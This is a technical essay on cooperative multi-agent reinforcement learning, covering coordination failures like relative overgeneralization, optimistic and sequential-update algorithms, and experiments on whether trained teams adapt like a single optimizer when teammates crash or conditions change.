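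The later steps require the partner to be very reliable. Suppose agent 1 usually plays C but plays something else a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, split equally between A and B. Agent 2 then earns $6 - 17.5\epsilon$ on average by playing B and $5 - 5\epsilon$ by playing C, so B is better only if $\epsilon$ is below 8%. Agent 1 gains from switching to B only if agent 2 plays actions other than B less than about 5.4% of the time.

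Exploration therefore has to fall before the agents can improve, but low exploration also makes improvement slow, because a policy that almost never tries B gets very few updates toward it. This may be why the agents in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues ended at 5, which isn't an equilibrium.

Claus and Boutilier argue that if exploration fades slowly enough and the learning rate meets the usual conditions, the probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium approaches 1. Their result doesn't establish which equilibrium the agents reach.

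Claus and Boutilier also studied agents that observe each other's actions and learn a value for every joint action, but the extra information helps little. Such an agent still rates each of its own actions by averaging over what it expects its partner to do, so it behaves much like an independent learner. In another of their games, two of these agents can settle on a joint action with a reward of 2 even though both have learned that another joint action has a reward of 10.

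### The pull toward safe actions

The agents avoid A at first because it is a bad choice with an unreliable partner. Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralization. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as a preference for a worse equilibrium over the best one because the worse equilibrium's actions do better when the partner acts arbitrarily.

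The climbing game shows how strong this pull can be. Suppose agent 2 plays A with probability $q$ and B otherwise. Agent 1's average payoffs are:

- $41q - 30$ for A
- $7 - 37q$ for B
- $6 - 6q$ for C

A is agent 1's best choice only if $q$ is above 77%, and B only if $q$ is below about 3%. In between, agent 1 should play C, although C is part of neither equilibrium.

Large penalties aren't necessary for relative overgeneralization. Wei and Luke give this example:

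| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

With a partner that chooses at random, action A earns an average reward of 3.3, B earns 3.7 and C earns 4.3. Agents that choose actions by these averages will tend to settle on C and receive 7 instead of 10.

Modern algorithms have the same problem. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained MAPPO on the climbing game, where it earned 7 per round. They also trained it on Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, in which two joint actions pay 10, a safe one pays 2, and two mismatches cost a penalty. MAPPO earned 10 per round when the penalty was 0, but only 2 when it was 25 or more. Once the penalty exceeds 8, the actions that can earn 10 pay less on average than the safe one against a random partner.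 *QSIM* (2026) still used the climbing game to test whether algorithms can escape local optima.

### Optimism as a remedy

One remedy is to judge each action by its best possible payoff. In the climbing game, these payoffs for agent 1 are 11 with A, 7 with B and 6 with C, so an optimistic agent tries A. Hysteretic Q-learning is a milder version of this approach.

Zhao and colleagues made PPO optimistic by replacing every negative advantage with zero, so a mistake by agent 2 no longer pushes agent 1 away from A. With this change, the agents earned 11 per round in the climbing game and 10 in every version of the penalty game.

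The change also helped in larger tasks. It beat strong existing methods in 13 of 19 tasks and matched them in the rest. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents trained with a rival method left all the deliveries to one cook. The optimistic agents learned to circle the kitchen, which sped up delivery. Zhao and colleagues suspect that relative overgeneralization held the rival method back, though they didn't isolate it as the cause.

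Optimism can also mislead agents when payoffs are partly random, so Wei and Luke start with agents that focus on the best outcomes and gradually shift them toward averages. Optimistic agents have another difficulty when several joint actions are equally good. In the penalty game, an optimistic agent rates both risky actions at 10, but its ratings don't indicate which one its partner will choose. Claus and Boutilier found that purely optimistic exploration did badly in this game. When they also weighted each action by how likely the partner was to match it, the agents reached a payoff of 10 every time.

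Agents that learn separately can find a team optimum with the right method. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) presents an algorithm that provably leads agents to team-optimal policies when these exist. The agents see the full state but not one another's actions.

### The XOR game

The game of choosing different numbers, which illustrated the strengths of policy gradients, isolates the problem of having several equally good solutions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call it the XOR game:

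| | Agent 2: 1 | Agent 2: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: 2** | 1 | 0 |

The proof that value decomposition can't represent these payoffs is by contradiction. Suppose agent 1's utility is higher for action 1 than for action 2. Under IGM, agent 1 must then play 1 in every joint action with the highest team value, so (2, 1) must have a lower value than (1, 2). But both pay 1. The same argument applies if agent 2's utility is higher for one of its actions. If each agent's two actions have equal utility, IGM makes all four joint actions equally good, which is also wrong.

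Under random play, VDN's best additive fit is 0.5 in every cell, so its values don't favor any action. In experiments where the agents tried every joint action equally often, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX all failed to fit the table. A pair that already favors one solution can still earn the full reward, but agents that share one utility network without agent labels can't favor different actions. They make the same greedy choice and earn 0, unless they break ties at random.

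An identical shared policy also fails. It earns at most half a point on average, and only when both agents choose each action half the time. That policy is a person-by-person optimum, because neither agent can gain by changing alone, but the team optimum earns twice as much.

Agents with separate policies can escape this point. If agent 1 becomes more likely to choose 1 and agent 2 less likely, each by a small amount $d$, the expected reward rises from 0.5 to $0.5 + 2d^2$. The difference between their policies then grows as they learn, but agents with an identical policy can never develop this difference.

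If all agents must use the same policy, the best reward they can achieve may fall quickly as the team grows. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider a game that gives a reward of 1 only if the first half of the team chooses one action and the second half chooses the other. The best identical policy has an expected reward of $2/2^n$ for $n$ agents, or about 0.002 for a team of ten.

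Identical policies aren't always a handicap. If we swap the names of one agent's actions, the XOR game becomes one that rewards the agents for choosing the same action, and an identical policy can solve it perfectly. Claus and Boutilier studied that version in 1998, with a reward of 10. Their independent learners quickly learned to coordinate, and reached each of the two solutions in about half the trials.

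Sharing a policy does not solve the climbing game either. Suppose two agents share a policy that always plays C, and the policy starts to play B occasionally. The reward rises by 1 when only agent 2 plays B, but falls by 5 when only agent 1 does. These cases are equally likely, so small steps toward B lower the expected reward, and the pair keeps playing C for a reward of 5. With separate policies, agent 2 could have switched to B first.

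#### Labels and taking turns

Labels solve this problem for agents that share weights. Fu and colleagues tested them in a small game called Bridge, where two agents have to swap places across a bridge too narrow for them to pass each other, so one has to step aside. The best possible score is −0.48.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate policies | −0.48 |
| Shared policy with labels | −0.48 |
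| Shared policy without labels | −0.64 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| QPLEX | −1.48 |

Labels also mattered in some StarCraft II battles. Removing them from a shared policy lowered the median win rate from 89% to 35% in the battle of 5 marines against 6, but made almost no difference in the battle of 10 mixed units against 12.

Another repair is for the agents to choose in sequence, with each one seeing the choices already made:

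$$\pi(a_1, a_2) = \pi_1(a_1)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid a_1)$$

When agents choose in sequence, agent 2 in the XOR game only has to choose the number that agent 1 didn't. Choosing in sequence also lets the team use several solutions. In a four-player version of the game, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn the reward. Fu and colleagues found that separate policies settled on one of these, while agents choosing in sequence learned all 24.

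The climbing game also becomes easier when the agents choose in sequence. Once agent 2 has learned the best reply to each of agent 1's actions, agent 1 can expect 11 from A, 7 from B and 6 from C. In *AgentMixer* (2024), a method of this kind found the best joint action, while MAPPO stayed at a local optimum.

In one StarCraft II battle, Fu and colleagues' agents used their extra information to learn a tactic in which two marines stood still and took turns shooting an enemy that moved toward whoever had just attacked it. The enemy kept turning from one marine to the other and died before it reached either. Marines that chose independently never learned this tactic. But agents that choose in sequence have to communicate their actions at every step, even after training, so they no longer satisfy the usual condition for decentralized execution. They also learn more slowly in large teams.

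### Updating one agent at a time

Even with separate policies, agents that update at the same time can interfere with each other's learning. Kuba and colleagues show this with a game whose reward is the product of two numbers, one from each agent. Each agent draws its number from a bell curve with variance 1 and learns only the mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.25 × 0.25 ≈ −0.06. The algorithm limits how far a policy can change in one update, which in this example lets each mean move by up to 1.

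| Who updates | Agent 1's mean | Agent 2's mean | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Agent 2 only | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.19 |
| Both at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.56 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

Either update alone would raise the reward, but together they lower it because the steps are too large. If both means moved by less than 0.5, the reward would rise, which fits the earlier result that small simultaneous policy-gradient steps follow the gradient of the team's return. When agent 2 updates after agent 1, it can take agent 1's new policy into account and move in the opposite direction.

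#### Splitting the advantage

Kuba and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea: heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimization (HATRPO) and a simpler version that resembles PPO (HAPPO). Both rely on a way of splitting the joint advantage, which measures how much better a joint action is than the team's current average. Let $Q_{1:j}$ be the expected return when the first $j$ agents take the given actions and the rest follow their current policies. Then

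$$A(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Bigl[ Q_{1:j}(s, a_1, \dots, a_j) - Q_{1:j-1}(s, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}) \Bigr]$$

Each term is one agent's advantage given the actions of the agents before it. In the sum, all values except the first and last cancel, so the equation holds in every fully cooperative game and for any order of the agents, without the restrictions that VDN and QMIX place on the team's value.

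In the idealized algorithm, the agents update in a random order. Each chooses the new policy with the highest score, which is the agent's own term, averaged over the new policies of the agents before it, minus a penalty for moving far from its old policy. An agent that keeps its old policy scores 0, so the best available score is never negative. Kuba and colleagues prove that the sum of these scores is a lower bound on the change in the team's expected return, so that return never falls.

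They also prove that if every order of updating the agents has a fixed chance of being used, every limit point of the algorithm is a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that the agents see the full state, have exact advantages and always keep some probability of trying each action. The practical algorithms estimate the advantages and replace the penalty with a simpler limit on how far each policy can change. HAPPO uses PPO's clipping, and multiplies each estimated advantage by the probability of the earlier agents' recorded actions under their updated policies, divided by the probability under their old ones.

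#### An equilibrium can still be a poor one

The climbing game shows why this guarantee doesn't extend to the team optimum. If both agents play B, they receive 7, and moving together to A would raise the reward by 4. But the algorithm scores each agent's move in turn. The first agent's move to A scores −37, because the reward drops to −30, and the second agent's move scores +41. The algorithm only makes changes that score at least 0 at every step, so it doesn't make the first move.

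Starting from random play, where the average payoff is −3.4, doesn't help. The joint action (A, A) has an advantage of 14.4, made up of −2.9 for the agent that goes first and +17.3 for the other. The joint action (C, B) has an advantage of only 9.4, but if agent 1 goes first, both terms are positive (7.1 and 2.3).

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, HAPPO received a reward of 7 per round in the climbing game and HATRPO averaged 6. The game's two deterministic equilibria give rewards of 7 and 11, so at least some HATRPO runs must have ended at other joint policies. The approximations in the practical algorithm may be the cause.

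Kuba and colleagues tested HATRPO and HAPPO on harder tasks, using simulated robots in which each agent controls a part of the body. Both beat IPPO and MAPPO, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. However, the IPPO and MAPPO agents shared weights, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from updating one agent at a time.

### What an ideal planner would do

The team optimum is the joint policy a single planner would choose if it could compare every joint policy in advance and then give each agent its part. Each agent's part could depend only on what that agent can observe. In the climbing game, the planner would only have to compare nine payoffs and choose the highest, which is 11.

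In most tasks, a planner that chose all the policies in advance would be too slow to be practical, because exact planning in a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a result by Tsitsiklis and Athans that even one-shot team problems are NP-hard in general when agents have different information. The planner therefore describes the ideal solution. VDN, QMIX, MAPPO and HAPPO instead start with some joint policy and use experience to improve it.

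### From one reward to one optimizer

An argument that a shared reward turns a team into a single optimizer might go like this:

1. Every agent receives the same reward during training.
2. So no agent can raise its own return at the team's expense.
3. Training changes each agent's policy in ways that raise the return.
4. So training ends at the joint policy that a single optimizer would choose.
5. A team with that joint policy will also act like a single optimizer when circumstances change.

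The shared reward makes the first premise true by definition, and the second follows from it. The third is roughly true if the updates are small or the agents take turns, but can fail when several agents make large changes at once.

The argument fails at the fourth claim. Two agents that receive 7 in the climbing game have no conflict of interest, and neither can improve the result alone. A single optimizer that controlled both actions would switch both to A. Training sometimes reaches the team optimum, as it does with separate policies in the XOR game, but the shared reward doesn't guarantee this.

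Single agents also get stuck at local optima, so a poor result doesn't prove that a team isn't a single optimizer. But in the climbing game, the team gets stuck only because two learners choose separately. A central controller treats the nine joint actions as nine separate options, and in Lyu and colleagues' experiments it always found the best one, which has a reward of 11.

The fifth claim doesn't follow even when training finds the best joint policy, because two cooks in a fixed kitchen can earn the top score by replaying a fixed sequence of moves. The most revealing tests of this claim are changes that require several agents to change their behavior together, such as a new kitchen layout where both cooks must reverse direction.

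## Does a trained team act like a single optimizer?

A team can settle for a mediocre routine and still act like a single optimizer, as long as its members change that routine together when it stops working. Suppose two cooks circle their kitchen in the slower direction, and someone then blocks the corridor. If both find a new route and keep delivering soups, they are doing what we would predict if we assumed that the pair was trying to deliver soups. We couldn't have told from their score before the corridor was blocked whether they could adapt this way.

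### What the hypothesis predicts

The single-optimizer hypothesis therefore has to predict more than high scores. For two cooks who stay together, it predicts that:

- if only one cook can see the recipe, the other will cook something different when the recipe changes;
- if one cook breaks down, the other will take over its work;
- if the kitchen changes, the cooks will move differently but still deliver soup.

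A team may pass such a test because it saw the same change in training, so the most informative changes are ones that never occurred in training. A failure is informative only if a better response existed, the agents could have noticed the change, and they had the skills to respond. Even an ideal planner that chose both cooks' policies in advance couldn't make a cook react to a breakdown that the cook can't detect.

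### Winning without looking

In a completely predictable task, a team can earn the top score by replaying fixed lists of moves. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) used this fact to test how much SMAC requires of its agents. They trained MAPPO and QMIX teams whose agents received only the time step and their own label. With MAPPO, these clock-only teams did as well as teams with normal observations in several battles, including one where both sides had 3 stalkers and 5 zealots. When 27 marines fought 30, observations helped a lot, but the clock-only team still won often. In 10 of the 14 battles, at least one of the two algorithms produced a good clock-only team.

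They also tried to predict a trained QMIX team's value estimates from the time step alone. For most of a battle, the typical error was only 5% to 10% of the average value.

SMACv2, a redesign of the SMAC benchmark, draws the unit types and starting positions at random for each battle and gives units the sight and attack ranges of the real game instead of one fixed range for all. Clock-only teams now fail in every scenario. QMIX and MAPPO teams with normal observations win roughly half of the battles between equal forces, but very few when 20 units face 23. The test battles come from the same random generator as the training battles, so these results show that the agents respond to what they see in situations like those in training, but not what they would do in different ones.

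### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues compared agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios and measured what the agents' actions depend on. They trained IPPO and MAPPO teams ten times each and gave every agent its own weights. For the StarCraft-style battles, they used a simulator called SMAX.

Most of their measures use entropy, written $\mathbb{H}$, which is a measure of unpredictability. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit. The information that $X$ gives about $Y$, for someone who already knows $Z$, is the amount by which it reduces the entropy of $Y$:

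$$\mathbb{I}(X; Y \mid Z) = \mathbb{H}(Y \mid Z) - \mathbb{H}(Y \mid X, Z)$$

Suppose a cook's current view leaves it equally likely to choose either of two pots. If knowing its past changes the odds to 3 to 1, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.81, so the past gave 0.19 bits of information. Tessera and colleagues divide each result by the starting entropy $\mathbb{H}(Y \mid Z)$. A score of 0 means $X$ doesn't help predict $Y$, and a score of 1 means $X$ removes all the uncertainty.

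In the measures below, $A^i_t$ and $O^i_t$ are agent $i$'s action and observation at step $t$, and $\tau^i_{t-1}$ is its record of earlier steps.

- The memory gap is the average return of agents with memory minus that of agents without it, $J(\pi_{\text{memory}}) - J(\pi_{\text{no memory}})$.
- History use is how much an agent's past helps to predict its action, given its current observation: $\mathbb{I}(\tau^i_{t-1}; A^i_t \mid O^i_t)$.
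- Private information flow is how much one agent's past and current observation help to predict a teammate's action, given everything the teammate has seen: $\mathbb{I}(\tau^i_{t-1}, O^i_t; A^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1}, O^j_t)$.
- Same-step coupling is how much one agent's action helps to predict a teammate's action at the same moment, given what both currently see: $\mathbb{I}(A^i_t; A^j_t \mid O^i_t, O^j_t)$.
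- Directed influence is how much one agent's past helps to predict a teammate's next action, given the teammate's own past, averaged over the episode: $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{I}(\tau^i_{t-1}; A^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1})$.

Memory counted as useful if the gap was statistically significant and the agents used their history. For the other measures, the researchers shuffled the order of each agent's actions within an episode and repeated the calculation. A property counted as present if the original value was higher than the shuffled average. A scenario qualified if at least one agent met the criterion under at least one training method.

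The table shows how many scenarios met each criterion.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory useful | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environments | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, fixed armies | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, random armies | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot bodies | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
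| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Agents used their history in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised scores in only 43% of them. The particle environments were the only family in which every scenario met all the criteria. The paper's abstract emphasizes that coordination often relies on brittle same-step coupling, which appeared in 65% of scenarios. Directed influence was more common, appearing in 81% of scenarios, including ten with no same-step coupling.

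#### What the measures can show

The figures for private information flow are hard to interpret because the true value of this measure is always 0 in a team with decentralized execution. Agent $j$ draws its action from a policy that depends only on its own history and observation. Once we know both, nothing agent $i$ has seen can change the probabilities of agent $j$'s actions.

Positive results must therefore come from approximations. The estimator can't fully account for a long history, and agent $i$'s observations may fill in some of what it misses about agent $j$'s observations. The shuffled data doesn't correct for this, because shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own observations. The increase in positive results, from one in five Overcooked kitchens to nine in 11 OvercookedV2 kitchens, may still reflect a real difference between the kitchens, but it doesn't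 establish that private information reached a teammate.

Same-step coupling should also be 0 for agents without memory, which act only on what they currently see. Agents with memory can have real coupling, but it could come from a fixed routine. For example, if two cooks count steps and replay matching lists of moves, each one's action helps predict the other's.

Counting steps might also explain some of the benefit from memory. Without a clock, an agent needs memory to keep track of time and so follow a routine. Memory improved scores in all nine SMAX battles with fixed armies, and Ellis and colleagues' teams had mastered the SMAC originals of two of these using only a clock. However, SMAX and SMAC differ, and Tessera and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

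Directed influence is the most relevant measure for the hypothesis. It leaves out agent $j$'s current observation, so it can detect information that reaches $j$ through what $i$ did earlier. But it can also be positive just because $i$ saw something before $j$ did. Even real influence may be unhelpful, for example when a cook has to step around a partner.

Tessera and colleagues note that all their measures describe statistical dependence in the policies that IPPO and MAPPO happened to learn.

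### When only one agent knows

One of the particle tasks directly tests whether private information reaches a teammate. A speaker that can't move sees which landmark is the goal, and a listener that can move receives only the speaker's messages. The listener learned to use the speaker's private information, and directed influence was higher here than in the other two particle tasks. Knowing the speaker's past removed more than 15% of the uncertainty about the listener's next action that remained after accounting for the listener's own past.

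This is what a single optimizer would do, but the task gives the agents a message channel and little to learn besides how to use it. Ellis and colleagues built a harder version of SMACv2 in which the agents have to find their own way to share information. Six units fight five enemies. The first unit to spot an enemy can see it as usual. Each of the others can see that enemy with probability $p$. Otherwise, the enemy stays invisible to that unit for the rest of the battle. Units can't send messages, so they would have to infer where hidden enemies are from how their teammates behave.

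With $p = 1$, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these battles. With $p = 0$, they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and they did little better with $p = 0.5$. Sharing the information would have helped the team a lot, but the agents mostly failed to share it, even though they had trained in these conditions from the start.

An ideal planner would also win less often with $p = 0$, because signaling through movement takes time. Nobody has calculated how well such a planner could do. The gap between the two settings is therefore an upper limit on how much the teams lost by failing to share information.

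### When a teammate breaks down

*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents take over a teammate's work. In the simplest task, two agents on a grid have to press two buttons within 20 steps. The team earns 5 points for each button and loses 1 point for each step. Each agent sees only its own position. Agents trained with QMIX learned to press one button each, by the shortest route. When one agent stopped working, the other pressed its own button and then wandered until time ran out.

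The surviving agent couldn't see that its partner had stopped, but it could have inferred this from the length of the game. The game ends as soon as both agents have pressed their buttons, so if it continues past the usual time, the second button must not have been pressed. A single optimizer would then send the surviving agent to press it. The agent had no reason to learn this in training, because its partner had always pressed the second button. Agents that had trained with occasional breakdowns did press both buttons.

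Zhao and colleagues also tested QMIX teams in StarCraft II, where a crashed unit acts at random for the whole battle. They compared ordinary teams with teams trained with crashes. During that training, the crash rate rose when the team was doing well and fell when it wasn't. The table gives the percentage of battles won when each unit had a 1% or 10% chance of crashing.

| Own units against enemy units | Ordinary, 1% | Ordinary, 10% | Crash-trained, 1% | Crash-trained, 10% |
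|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 67 | 57 | 89 | 79 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against the same | 85 | 44 | 88 | 52 |
| 8 marines against 5 zealots | 94 | 72 | 94 | 81 |
| 8 stalkers against 3 stalkers and 5 zealots | 89 | 69 | 94 | 71 |

These averages include many battles without a crash. In a team of eight, at least one unit crashes in about 8% of battles at the lower rate and 57% at the higher one. From this, we estimate that when a crash occurred, the ordinary marines won roughly 52% of battles and the crash-trained marines 70%, so the ordinary team was losing battles it could have won. In the evenly matched battle of stalkers and zealots, the estimates are 7% for the ordinary team and 20% for the crash-trained one. Losing a unit there may make defeat almost certain, however well the others respond.

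Crash training may also teach better tactics in general. The 3 stalkers improved by 22 points even at the 1% rate, where only 3% of battles involved a crash. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a learner has little incentive to look for other strategies once a simple one wins. Their 8 stalkers, for instance, learned only to keep attacking, though a team short of units would do better to send some members to lure the zealots away.

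#### A teammate that turns against the team

A teammate that works against the team is a harsher test than one that malfunctions. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a team of four marines to fight three, then put one of the four under the control of a policy trained to do as much harm as possible. The other three could still win, since they faced only three enemies.

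Most teams did badly. With MADDPG, the centralized-critic method from Lowe and colleagues, the compromised marine walked away and two teammates followed it, leaving the last one to fight alone. MAPPO marines stopped concentrating their fire and no longer retreated from enemies at the right moments. The researchers' own method trains agents alongside a compromised teammate and has each agent estimate which teammate is compromised. Marines trained this way kept up both tactics and earned close to the maximum reward.

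Unlike the crash tests, this experiment shows that a much better response was possible. But the harmful policy had been trained against each team specifically to exploit its weaknesses. In another deliberate attack, described in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), tampering with one agent's observations cut a StarCraft team's win rate from 98.9% to 0%.

#### Drones that do compensate

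The most favorable evidence comes from simulated drones that collect data from sensors on the ground. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, gave every drone the same reward: 10 points for each new sensor the team reached, and a small penalty for each step without one. They trained a shared policy on teams of one to eight drones, and no drone failed during a training mission.

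They then made drones fail permanently at random moments. When each drone had a 0.2% chance of failing at every step, the teams completed 99.7% of missions, about the same as without failures. Training with failures brought no consistent benefit. These missions took only about 31 seconds on average, so few drones may have failed.

In a harder test, teams started with five drones and the failure probability went as high as 1. A probability of 1 leaves only one drone after the first step. The policy trained on different team sizes still succeeded in most missions, but the success rate of a policy trained only on teams of five fell sharply as failures became more frequent.

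The survivors redistributed the work without training for failures, but they had trained with every team size they could end up with. Each drone receives the positions of the nearest uncollected sensors and working teammates. When a drone fails, it disappears from the others' observations, and the rest of the mission looks like an ordinary one for a smaller team. A rule such as "go to a nearby sensor that no teammate is closer to" would work equally well before and after the failure.

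Another result from Lamenza and colleagues fits the hypothesis poorly. A single drone finished in 119 seconds on average, but a team of two took 149. Teams of three finished in 85 seconds when each drone could see both teammates, and in 47 when it could see only the nearest. A single optimizer shouldn't do worse with more information or with an extra drone, which it could park. They trained each policy only once, so another training run might not repeat this pattern.

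### Other team sizes and other places

The drone policy also worked in teams much larger than any it had trained in. The average time fell from 25 seconds with eight drones to 16 seconds with 20 drones. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) copied one agent's policy from a team of four to every member of teams of three, four and five, without further training. In the team of four, this lowered the reward by only 7%.

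Success with more agents doesn't require much coordination, or even a team objective, if each agent can do useful work nearby. In *MARLAS*, Pan, Manjanna and Hsieh (2022) trained five robots on a single map to visit the places with the most valuable data. The policy also worked on other maps, with other team sizes, and when individual robots failed. But the training updates used each robot's own return. A robot that looks for unvisited data for itself will also visit places that a missing teammate would have covered.

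For a broader view of how teams cope with disturbances, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. Their 18 tasks involved robot hands, small drones, traffic signals and power grids. They distinguish two abilities. Robustness is the return a team earns while a disturbance continues, such as noise in its observations. Resilience is what it earns afterward, starting from the state $s_u$ in which the disturbance left it:

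$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_u}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t \ge t_u} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_{t_u} = s_u\Bigr]$$

Resilience is closer to what the single-optimizer hypothesis predicts, because it measures whether the team gets back on course.

Teams with higher ordinary scores were also more robust and resilient under mild disturbances, but this connection weakened as the disturbances became more severe. How well a team coped with one type of disturbance poorly predicted how well it coped with another. For example, a team could tolerate random errors in every agent's actions but fail when a single agent's observations became noisy.

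If these teams had a general ability to steer back toward their objective, we might expect it to help with many kinds of disturbance. The results show little sign of that, but they don't rule out such an ability. Noisy observations and faulty actions cause different problems, and a team that can handle one may still be unable to handle the other.

Developers can also train agents directly for changed conditions. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) modified VDN, QMIX and QTRAN so that the agents prepare for the worst environment within a certain distance of the training one. All the agents have to prepare for the environment that is worst for the team, because if each prepared for its own worst case, the actions they chose might no longer work well together. The modified methods did better than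 the originals in changed versions of a building-climate simulator and of SMAC.

### Would harder tasks produce a single optimizer?

High scores on an undemanding benchmark neither support nor undermine the hypothesis that a trained team acts like a single optimizer. If a fixed routine is the best plan, a single optimizer would follow it, and so would two agents that had memorized their moves. This applies to much of SMAC and probably to most of the original Overcooked kitchens, which Gessler and colleagues describe as having straightforward solutions. More varied levels don't necessarily help. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) points out that some programs that generate new Overcooked kitchens accept any layout that has a solution, including ones that one cook could handle alone.

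Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that agents learn to do more when their tasks demand it, and there is good evidence for this. Agents learned to use their observations in SMACv2, to follow a speaker's messages, and to press a broken partner's button, in each case because training rewarded it. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents on many tasks, each written as a small diagram of goals to reach and places to avoid. The agents' policies also worked on other kinds of task, and in one case an agent held a door open for its teammate.

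But this reply could mean that agents learn whatever response their training rewards, which a team could do by collecting separate rules, such as "if the game is still going after ten steps, press the other button." It could also mean that enough variety in training teaches a team to pursue its objective in new kinds of situations. The hypothesis depends on the second claim, and so far the evidence mostly supports the first. Even the drones' success in handling failures depended on practice with smaller teams.

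Some failures may occur simply because the agents lack the information they need to respond. *Beyond Training Time, Test-Time Coordination is Essential for Cooperative MARL* (2026) argues that agents acting separately usually have no way to regain coordination once they lose it, and proposes that they communicate occasionally during the task. The drones, which compensated well, constantly shared their positions and the list of sensors still to visit, while the button-pressing agents shared no information.

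A fair test would therefore use changes that every agent can see. Researchers could train a team on several kinds of change, such as blocked corridors, broken pots and missing teammates, and then test it on a new kind, such as a counter that stops accepting soup while a second one opens. Training would need many layouts, because single agents also memorize the levels they train on. *Certifying cooperation* cites a platform game in which agents trained on 4,000 levels still did clearly worse on new ones.

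The researchers could then train a central controller on the same kitchens. If neither the controller nor the team adapted to the new change, the training would have been too narrow to test the hypothesis. If the controller moved both cooks to the new counter while the separate agents kept returning to the old one, the result would count against the claim that demanding tasks turn a team into a single optimizer.

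## Does each agent come to represent the team's goal?

Two cooks, like the onion carrier and its serving partner, could adapt to many changes in their kitchen even if neither represented soup deliveries. To find out what one cook has learned, we first need to know which rules its training could have produced. Then we can examine its network or give it a partner that doesn't do the usual job.

### What training selects for

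In 1970, George Price published an equation for how natural selection changes a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models, to track traits that spread during training although the reward function doesn't target them. The part of the equation that describes selection is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Let $z$ be 1 in episodes where a cook keeps the pots full and 0 in the others, and let $w$ be the team's return. Bars denote averages. Suppose the cook keeps the pots full in half of all episodes, and the pair earns 200 points in those episodes and 100 in the rest. The covariance is 25 and the average return is 150, so the share of episodes with full pots rises by 25/150, from 50% to 67%. If the return didn't depend on whether the pots were full, the covariance would be 0 and the share would stay the same.

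Policy gradients work in a similar way, although neural networks don't reproduce. If a single weight sets the log-odds of choosing one behavior over another, the derivative of the expected return with respect to that weight equals this covariance.

The equation doesn't depend on why the cook keeps the pots full. Training selects for any rule that raises the team's return with the teammates and tasks the agent meets. A habit can also spread because it accompanies a useful rule. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, the cooks that used only the top pot may have acquired that habit this way.

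A narrow role is therefore enough when teammates and tasks never change. Suppose that a cook's partner serves soup in a fraction $p$ of training episodes and never serves in the others. A cook that only carries onions earns 200 points in the first case and 0 in the second. A cook that also checks for waiting soup, and serves it if nobody else does, earns 195 in the first case, because checking takes time, and 120 in the second. The second cook does better on average if

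$$120(1-p) > 5p$$

which holds if $p$ is below 96%. If the partner always serves, training slightly favors the cook that never checks.

Even the cook that checks may have only two roles and a rule for switching between them. A representation of the goal becomes more useful as the number of situations grows. A cook with separate rules needs practice in each situation, but one that can predict which actions lead to soups could work out a response to a situation it has never met. Training may not produce such a representation, even when it would be useful.

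Evidence about what agents represent can concern any of these:

- **Facts about teammates.** A cook's network may encode how quickly its partner serves.
- **The goal.** The network may encode which soup the team should make, or whether a delivery is likely.
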